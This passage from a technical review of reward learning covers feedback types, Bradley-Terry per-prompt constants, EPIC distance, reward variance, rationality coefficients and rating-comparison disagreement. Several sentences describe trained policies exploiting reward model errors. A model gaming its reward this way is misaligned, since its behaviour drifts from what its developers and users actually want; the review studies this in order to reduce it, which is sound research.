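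Larian and colleagues studied limited budgets using *machine teaching*, in which a teacher who knows the true reward picks the feedback that will best convey it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as contact with lava, and the feedback contains no errors. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights, and the researchers measured how much of the weight space remained.

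In a small grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity for any amount of feedback up to 20 pieces. One demonstration shows that each action was at least as good as every alternative in that state, while a comparison ranks only one pair of options. With 15 or more pieces of feedback, comparisons came close to demonstrations, while corrections and stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least ambiguity, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

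These budgets count pieces of feedback, not money or time, so they favor demonstrations, which usually take longer to give. The long-run advantage of comparisons over corrections comes from comparing runs with different start states, whereas a correction starts from the same state as the original run. Chatbot annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons lack this advantage.

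Larian and colleagues then paired demonstrations with one other feedback type in two sets of 50 environments, and tested the learned rewards in ten held-out environments from each set. Their algorithm first chose informative environments and then informative feedback within them. Every mixture came close to zero regret, but so did each type alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing environments carefully but weak evidence for mixing feedback types.

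The random baseline shows that the particular feedback can matter. In mazes with lava, randomly selected stops worked better than randomly selected comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

### One unknown constant per prompt

For a chatbot, the prompt is the start state, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave one number per prompt undetermined. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't change if we add a number C(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the score of every answer to x. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models with different values of C(x) can therefore fit the data equally well.

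This constant doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best. It also doesn't affect the exact form of *policy gradient* training, the usual way to optimise a language model against a reward model. This method makes an answer more likely if its score exceeds the policy's average score for the prompt, and the constant shifts both by the same amount.

Comparing scores across prompts causes problems because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. Suppose a developer keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring answers in a dataset for further training. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another, and the developer may mostly keep answers to prompts whose constants happened to be high.

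The constant can also distort an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. In this example, three models score two answers to one prompt. In the last two columns, model 1 has a constant of +10 and model 2 has a constant of −10.

| | A | B | A with constants | B with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
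| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each model still ranks the answers as before, but the median now favours B because it takes the scores of model 3, whose constant lies between the other two. The minimum would take the scores of model 2, which has the lowest constant. The constants don't change which answer the mean favours, because averaging them adds the same amount to the scores of A and B.

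Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two answers' scores, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero and makes the models' scores comparable. But the penalty can't recover how good the answers are, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones would both average zero.

Ratings can supply this missing information. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the constant is not a problem for reward models trained on judgements of single answers, such as whether a summary is factually accurate. If someone rates both answers to one prompt 1 and both answers to another 5, the ratings show that they judged the second pair better, which comparisons within prompts cannot show. The ordered logit model makes scores comparable across prompts by using the same cutpoints for all of them.

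This works only if people use the scale the same way for every prompt. If they grade poems against other poems and proofs against other proofs, the cutpoints change from prompt to prompt and the constant is unknown again.

Another option is to compare answers to different prompts, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) recommend in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They find no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt. Comparisons across prompts would link the constants, but it is unclear what a person means by preferring a recipe to a sonnet.

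### Whether the order of answers is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. This is true for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

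Training a policy is different because improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the best available policy. Suppose one policy gives the better answer to a medical question, and another gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. They would label the data identically, so any algorithm that uses only those labels would choose the same policy for both developers, and it would be the wrong policy for one of them.

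The proof applies only when the policy can't give the better answer to both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is common, citing a DPO run in which the loss on 27% of validation examples ended higher than it started. Overfitting could explain part of this increase, but a network with shared parameters plausibly has to make some trade-offs.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They avoid ordinary rating scales because the difference between a 1 and a 5 has no fixed size. The amount still concerns two answers to the same prompt, so C(x) remains unknown. But it measures the differences in a common unit, which lets training prioritize a large improvement on one prompt over small improvements on several others.

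The Bradley-Terry model can infer the size of the difference between two answers from how often people choose each one, but Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. A neural network can partly make up for this by pooling comparisons of similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows.

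But Whitfill and Slocum have a second objection, which more data doesn't remove. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same in both cases, although the difference in medical advice matters far more.

To test their proposal, Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The annotators said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the difference between two answers to the stated amount.

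In the first experiment, annotators compared pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts. The version trained on amounts favoured the model the annotators preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The second experiment used simulated preferences and a language model with 7 billion parameters. There, the version trained on amounts had a 50% higher average ground-truth reward, but its training labels were exact differences in reward, which no annotator could provide.

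In the third experiment, training a language model on the human amounts produced smaller gains. The model favoured the preferred answer about equally often with the amounts (51.6%) and without them (51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

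These results support collecting cardinal feedback, but they don't show that people can report it accurately. People didn't have to pay the prices they gave, and the method's guarantee assumes that an improvement priced at $5 is worth exactly five times one priced at $1. Christiano and colleagues also found, using simulated robots, that more detailed labels aren't always easier to learn from.

### How far off a learned reward is

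To check a learned reward against a ground-truth reward, researchers need a measure that ignores harmless differences. Simple correlation doesn't ignore them. In the chair example, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.998 across the three moves, as if they were opposites.

Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

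C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If a potential raises the reward for entering a state, it lowers the average reward for leaving that state by a matching amount, so the extra terms remove the shaping. EPIC then computes

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of moves. As *STARC* (2023) explains, rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. This is the distance between the two chair rewards. Exact opposites have a distance of 1.

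A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a developer can lose by training on the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is large when an optimal policy for either reward makes some moves much more often than they appear in the sample. The limit assumes training finds the best policy for the learned reward.

The role of K explains how a reward model can have a low average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 sampled answers perfectly and overrates the last one by 10 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.1. But if the mistake makes that answer score highest, a policy trained hard enough will give answers like it all the time, and the mean squared error on the policy's answers will be 100.

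A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this danger. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with this penalty, two rewards that are close on the starting model's answers lead to policies with similar expected reward. But the distance between the rewards is multiplied by a factor that can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute score and λ is the strength of the penalty. This limit rises quickly as the penalty weakens. If M is 1, it is about 7 for λ = 1 and almost 5 billion for λ = 0.1.

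The same work proves that averaging n unbiased reward models shrinks the gap between the policy and the best one at a rate of 1/√n. The reward models have to be unbiased because averaging can't remove an error they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, because of such shared errors, ensembles reduced how much policies exploited reward model errors but didn't stop it.

They also found that finite data leaves much more undetermined than the constant for each prompt. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same comparisons, changing only the random seeds. Among models of the same size, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

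### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on the gaps between scores, but training speed does. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by *reward variance*, the variance of scores across the policy's current answers. If these answers all score nearly the same, none is far above average, so policy gradient has little to reinforce.

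The researchers prove that, even if a reward model ranks answers perfectly, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the model's scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Even on the same scale, a reward model can have low variance if its scores differ mostly on answers that the policy almost never gives.

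Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models and built a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the five trained models worked better than the ground truth.

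After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model and shouldn't be taken to mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important in longer runs, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model eventually starts to exploit its errors.

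The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. If a reward model gives different scores to the answers one language model often writes, but equal scores to the answers another often writes, only the first will learn quickly from it.

Some errors can even speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, the mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. In their simplest model, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage over this average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre one.

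The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. An error can also slow training without changing the order of policies, so potential shaping, which never changes the best policy, may still affect how quickly training finds it.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes that are probably harmless, such as ranking two answers wrongly when the worse one still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Even if a second type of feedback makes a reward model more accurate,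 a developer still has to train a policy to find out whether the added feedback improves it.

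## What happens when some types are noisier than others

When a developer combines several types of feedback, the rationality coefficient β of each type acts as its weight. Consider again the annotator who prefers answer A to answer B and then rates B "high", where A's reward is 2 higher than B's under hypothesis H1 and 2 lower under H2. The comparison multiplies the odds for H1 by exp(2β), and the rating multiplies them by 0.18/0.62. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

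log-odds of H1 = 2β − 1.23

If the developer assumes β = 3 for the comparison, H1 has a probability of about 99%, and it would take five "high" ratings of B to outweigh the one comparison. With β = 0.2, the same answers from the annotator give H1 a probability of about 30%, and the rating counts three times as much as the comparison.

Developers often set this weight without measuring how reliable people are. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work usually left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) still fixes β at 1 when learning from people it simulates with β = 20. In a mixture of feedback types, the same mismatch would give the comparisons far too little weight. Some recent methods do separate the types. For example, Baur and colleagues give each one its own noise parameter.

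### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a default value is good enough, and found that it does much more harm when it is too high than when it is too low. They explain the asymmetry with three propositions, in which β̂ is the value the learner assumes:

- If the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, meaning that no other reward makes the feedback more probable.
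- The learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. At β̂ = 0 it ignores the feedback and keeps its prior. As β̂ grows without limit, it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises.

The last result comes from a simple bound. If the person's choice c has a return that is d lower than the best option's, then

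P(c | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ d)

For a mistake that lowers the reward by 2, the limit is 0.67 at β̂ = 0.2, 0.14 at β̂ = 1 and 0.0025 at β̂ = 3. A learner that assumes β̂ = 3 therefore treats one such mistake as strong evidence against the truth.

The proposition about errorless people is too strong as stated. The Boltzmann likelihood rises with the gap in reward between the chosen option and the others, so a reward that exaggerates this gap fits an errorless choice better than the true reward does. A weaker claim is enough for the argument, and it holds for any β̂. The true reward never makes an errorless choice less probable than a random pick would. Setting β̂ too low therefore slows learning but doesn't turn errorless choices into evidence against the true reward.

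This reasoning covers one type of feedback at a time and doesn't fully carry over to mixtures. Underestimating β for one type gives the other types too much influence. If the annotator's comparisons have β = 3 but the learner cautiously assumes 0.2, it ends up 70% confident in H2, when the evidence makes H1 99% probable. Ghosal and colleagues' recommendation to err on the low side is therefore safe in a mixture only if the learner discounts all the types in proportion.

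### Fitting β in a simulated grid

Most of their experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner. Each tile had one of four colours, and the reward gave a value to each colour. Moves sometimes went wrong at random. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards, few enough that it could calculate the posterior exactly.

To estimate β, the researchers first had the simulated person answer five queries about each of four calibration rewards that the learner already knew. They chose the β̂ that made the 20 responses most probable. The person then answered five queries about a new, hidden reward. The researchers measured regret, scaled so that 1 means acting on the learned reward was no better than acting at random.

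When simulated people were very noisy, fitting β led to much lower regret than using the default of 1, and did almost as well as knowing the true β. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the default was too low, using it barely increased regret, but it made the learned values of the colours less accurate.

Calibration used four times as much feedback as learning the hidden reward did. A comparison with equal total feedback would have given the default learner 25 queries about the hidden reward instead of five. The extra feedback is easier to justify if one calibration serves many later tasks.

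Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases. *Myopic* people undervalued later rewards. *Extremal* people gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a trajectory. *Optimistic* people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and *pessimistic* people underestimated it. When people gave demonstrations, fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias but not with optimism, and it often did much worse than using a correct model of the bias. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model, though each figure had an uncertainty of around 0.1.

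A fitted β is useful only if it carries over from the calibration rewards to the hidden one. The best β was nearly the same across rewards for myopic people but varied for optimistic people. When the optimism was strong, no candidate reward reproduced their behaviour well. Even a stable β and a close fit weren't always enough to identify the true reward, because many different rewards fitted the demonstrations of extremely myopic people about equally well.

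A bias can also affect one type of feedback and not another. Somebody who misjudges how a robot will move may demonstrate badly, but the misjudgement doesn't matter when they compare two finished runs. In the myopia experiments, fitting β helped substantially with comparisons, though over a narrower range of bias, and made little difference with stops.

### Why the most informative type depends on β

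Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are reliable, even though a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories and a comparison is a choice between two. When they gave all three feedback types the same β, demonstrations were the most informative at high values and comparisons at low ones.

For example, suppose a robot can take 100 routes, and ten of them each cross a tile of a different colour. One colour is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The robot must identify the valuable colour, which takes 3.3 bits of information. It can ask a person either to demonstrate any one of the 100 routes or to compare two of the coloured routes. The table gives the expected information from one answer of each type.

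| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 bits | 0.032 bits |
| 2 | 0.091 bits | 0.095 bits |
| 10 | 3.30 bits | 0.20 bits |

At β = 1, the person usually demonstrates one of the 90 plain routes, which gives no information about the colours. A comparison excludes those routes, so it is more than twice as informative as a demonstration. At β = 10, the person almost always demonstrates the right route, while a comparison is usually between two worthless colours, so the person picks between them at random.

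This weakens the case for always collecting demonstrations before comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, but not that the demonstrations are worth collecting.

In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own queries. Ghosal and colleagues have it pick the query with the highest expected information gain:

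gain(q) = E[ D_KL( P(R | answer to q) ‖ P(R) ) ]

Here D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far an answer would move the posterior from the current beliefs P(R), and E averages over the possible answers. The assumed β now affects both which query the learner selects and how it interprets the answer.

To separate the two effects, the researchers used either the correct β or a default for selecting queries, and likewise for interpreting the feedback. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. Using the correct β to select queries mattered most, because it led the learner to ask for comparisons. Interpreting those comparisons with the default was fairly harmless, since the default was below their true value.

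In another test, the default β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Even with the wrong β, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations, which was a good choice, but it then gave them far too much weight. Here the β used to interpret feedback mattered more than the β used to choose which type to ask for. A wrong β can also harm a reward model when the learner interprets every answer sensibly, because it may have asked for the wrong type.

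### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, with the value of every colour shown on the screen. The researchers made demonstrating difficult by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. They made comparing easy by setting no time limit and showing how long each route spent on each colour.

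For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between the two types (p = 0.0001).

These results show that fitting β can help with real mistakes, but the researchers created the difference in difficulty that made it useful. The study doesn't show how much reliability differs between types in ordinary annotation. The 35 results came from only seven people, so they were not fully independent. Everyone gave all their demonstrations before their comparisons, so some of the difference between the types may reflect practice.

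### Estimating β without a known reward

Calibration requires people to act as if they had a goal that the researcher chose. This is easy when the goal is defined by numbers on coloured tiles, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult in other settings. For a chatbot, a developer could use questions with known answers, but an annotator who is reliable on factual questions about presidents may not be as reliable when judging poems.

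Without calibration, it is hard to tell an unreliable person from one who sees little difference between the options, because comparisons alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward.

This conclusion is too pessimistic for mixed feedback, where relative reliability matters more than the absolute value of β. *Relatively Rational* (2024) shows that if several people share the same preferences, the ratios between their β values can be estimated from their choices without any calibration data. The same should hold for feedback types that share one reward. If comparisons follow the reward twice as closely as demonstrations do, we could estimate that ratio even though the overall scale stays arbitrary. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest fitting β on feedback about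 an unknown reward, by averaging over candidate rewards.

But a ratio estimated this way measures agreement with the shared reward, and the learner has to infer that reward from the same data. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of comparisons that consistently favour long answers and a few hundred ratings that don't. The reward that fits best may favour long answers, which makes the ratings look noisy. The learner would then give less weight to the ratings, the only feedback that could have corrected the bias.

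### When reliability varies with the situation

One β per type, or even per person, may still be too coarse. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make reliability a function of context x, such as the annotator's background:

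β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

The developer supplies the functions ψ₀ and ψ, and the algorithm learns the weights γ together with the reward. It alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting γ, holding the other fixed each time. A negative β(x) describes an annotator who tends to choose the worse answer.

The known part, ψ₀, must not be zero everywhere, because it sets the scale that prevents the algorithm from offsetting higher reliability with smaller rewards. This replaces calibration with an assumption about people's baseline reliability. If the assumption is right and the algorithm starts close enough to the true values, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. In simulations that satisfied the model, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time. The assumed baseline is harder to check with real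 annotators than in a simulation.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and sets β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as ignoring how common something is. The formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

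The researchers built a dataset in which each question has an unbiased answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who chose the biased answer at varying rates. They trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train language models. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the unbiased answer. Before this training, the language model gave it 42.4% of the time.

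| Biased choices per unbiased choice | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, did about as badly as 1 at the three-to-one ratio. This makes sense because a constant β gives every comparison the same weight, so the biased majority still outweighs the rest. Random values of β didn't help either.

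The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge is in effect a second source of feedback that can veto the annotators' choices. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random β, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's choices, so the experiment doesn't show how much the annotators' choices contributed. Another limitation is that all the choices were simulated.

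### Choosing the type of feedback to ask for

Differences in reliability also affect how to spend an annotation budget. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a comparison gives about the gap between two rewards is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first option. When p is near 1/2, one comparison from an annotator with β = 1 gives about as much information as 25 from an annotator with β = 0.2. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together for this reason.

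A learner can also use expected information to choose between feedback types, if it accounts for their costs. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which are assigned costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5. It divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration needs only 1.9 times as much information as a thumbs-up to be the better choice, even though its cost is four times as high.

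When the robot ignored how much effort each type of feedback took, it asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons in three of four simulated tasks. In the fourth, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections first. When it accounted for effort, it asked for more of the low-effort ratings. Across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better on average than robots that used only one type of feedback or always began with three demonstrations. But the simulated teacher chose the best option it could find, and the robot assumed β = 20 for every type. Ghosal and colleagues would expect an initial demonstration to be valuable under these conditions, so the experiment doesn't show what the robot should ask an unreliable person for.

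Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also account for the chance that a person will respond. Their robot learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking vases on the way to its goal. It first finds situations where its predictions have been wrong, then picks a feedback type based on how informative each type has been, its cost, and how likely the person is to respond. Types it has rarely tried get a bonus.

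In four simulated tasks, this robot caused side effects similar to or less severe than those of the alternatives, including the method of Ghosal and colleagues. However, Anand and Saisubramanian attribute that method's worse results to a reward function that didn't fully represent mild and severe side effects. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing feedback types well. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that all feedback is accurate, which removes the problem β is meant to solve.

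Expected information gain depends on β because the learner has to predict how likely each answer is. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the query whose least helpful answer would reduce the error most. This rule doesn't need answer probabilities, but the learner must still know how answers relate to the reward.

Another approach is to make people more reliable instead of estimating how unreliable they are. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people teaching a robot can attend to only some aspects of a task at once. Their robot identifies which features the initial teaching left unclear, asks for comparisons that target those features, and explains what to look at. In simulations with few queries, targeting the comparisons improved on a standard active learner by up to 30.8%. In a user study,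 the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

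## The systematic errors that each type carries

A low β makes a learner discount noisy feedback, but it can't correct an error that always points the same way. Researchers can look for such errors by collecting two types of feedback on the same behaviour and checking whether they agree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this with ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers. They reported that the two disagreed about 60% of the time, though the disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests.

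### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Alpaca-7B wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, which gave 42,000 pairs with both kinds of label. Paid annotators did the same for 500 pairs. The researchers then converted the ratings into implied comparisons, so that a 5 and a 4 count as a preference and two 5s count as a tie. The implied and direct comparisons did not match in 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5.

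The table breaks down the human labels.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Only 14.2% of the pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%) are direct contradictions, where the ratings favour one answer and the comparison favours the other. In another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The forms made this mismatch more likely, because people were asked on the comparison form to use the tie option sparingly, but nothing discouraged them from giving two answers the same score.

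Agreement is still poor. When both methods picked a winner, they contradicted each other about a third of the time. Across all pairs, they agreed on 40.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance given each method's share of ties and wins. GPT-3.5 did no better, with 42% agreement compared with 38% expected by chance.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is between people, because 13 annotators gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. The disagreement therefore does not by itself show that people value different things when they rate and when they compare. Within the comparisons, Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth annotator matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings matched the comparisons 63% of the time, and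 chance would give about 56%.

Changing the type of feedback therefore reduced agreement about as much as changing the annotator did. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the ratings and the comparisons each pooled three people's answers. Two pooled judgments should agree more than one person agrees with a group, so some of the disagreement may come from a real difference between the types.

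People also answer the same question differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Dismissing a few careless annotators probably wouldn't solve this, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators in one dataset varied continuously in consistency, with no distinct group of bad ones.

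The written explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected from annotators are the best evidence that people look at different things when they compare answers than when they rate them. Annotators saw two answers to an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people. Neither answer contained a blank. One was short and dull, and the other was a long story about peeling an orange that gave away its own solution. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, one of them because the alternative was boring. The people who rated each answer on its own checked it against the instructions, and they gave the story 2 out of 7 and the dull answer 4.

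Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each painting. For the same pairs, all five experts agreed 42% of the time when they compared the paintings directly and 29% of the time when the researchers inferred the comparisons from ratings. The experts rated first and compared at least two days later, so familiarity with the paintings may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that converting ratings into comparisons adds disagreement beyond what differences between annotators would explain.

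Later work with AI judges finds less conflict than Bansal and colleagues did. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 10,800 pairs and a five-point scale, and also counted mismatched ties as conflicts. GPT-4o's ratings and comparisons conflicted in 28% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B's in 23%. But GPT-3.5's conflicted in only 24%, less than half its earlier rate, so better judges can't fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues balanced their dataset so every score level appeared equally often, which probably left fewer close pairs.

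Small errors can reverse the ranking of a close pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of an AI judge's inconsistency are often the least important for ranking one system against another. They can matter more for a reward model, because a policy's answers to a prompt may become similar as it improves, and the reward model then has to compare close alternatives most of the time.

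### What each label does to the selected answers

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

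| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained on the same type of feedback. The human evidence for this is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. Training on comparisons leads by 5.9 points when people compare, but training on ratings leads by only 0.7 points when people rate, or about four wins out of 553.

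The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. In one test, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so only the labels differed. The reward model trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared responses, and the one trained on converted ratings won by 46% to 42% when GPT-3.5 rated them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so a reward model could do well by copying GPT-3.5's habits.

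When the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers, the differences shrank to about one point in each direction, so best-of-64 selection may exaggerate how much label type matters to a trained policy. Still, a developer who adds ratings to a set of comparisons and evaluates the result only by comparisons could miss some of what the ratings contributed.

### Ceilings and personal scales in ratings

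Ratings of good behaviour tend to cluster at the top of the scale. About 80% of Alpaca's answers scored above 4 out of 7, and people gave many of them a 7. GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of the answers but rated most of them 5 or 6, which also produced many ties.

Ratings distinguish answers less well as a policy improves, because more answers get the top mark. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 5, and the highest cutpoint in the ordered logit model is 0. Both get the top mark about 95% of the time, so ratings rarely separate them. A rater comparing them directly, with β = 1, picks the better one 88% of the time. The ordered logit model loses information about the difference between the answers, but it doesn't pull their scores together as squared error does.

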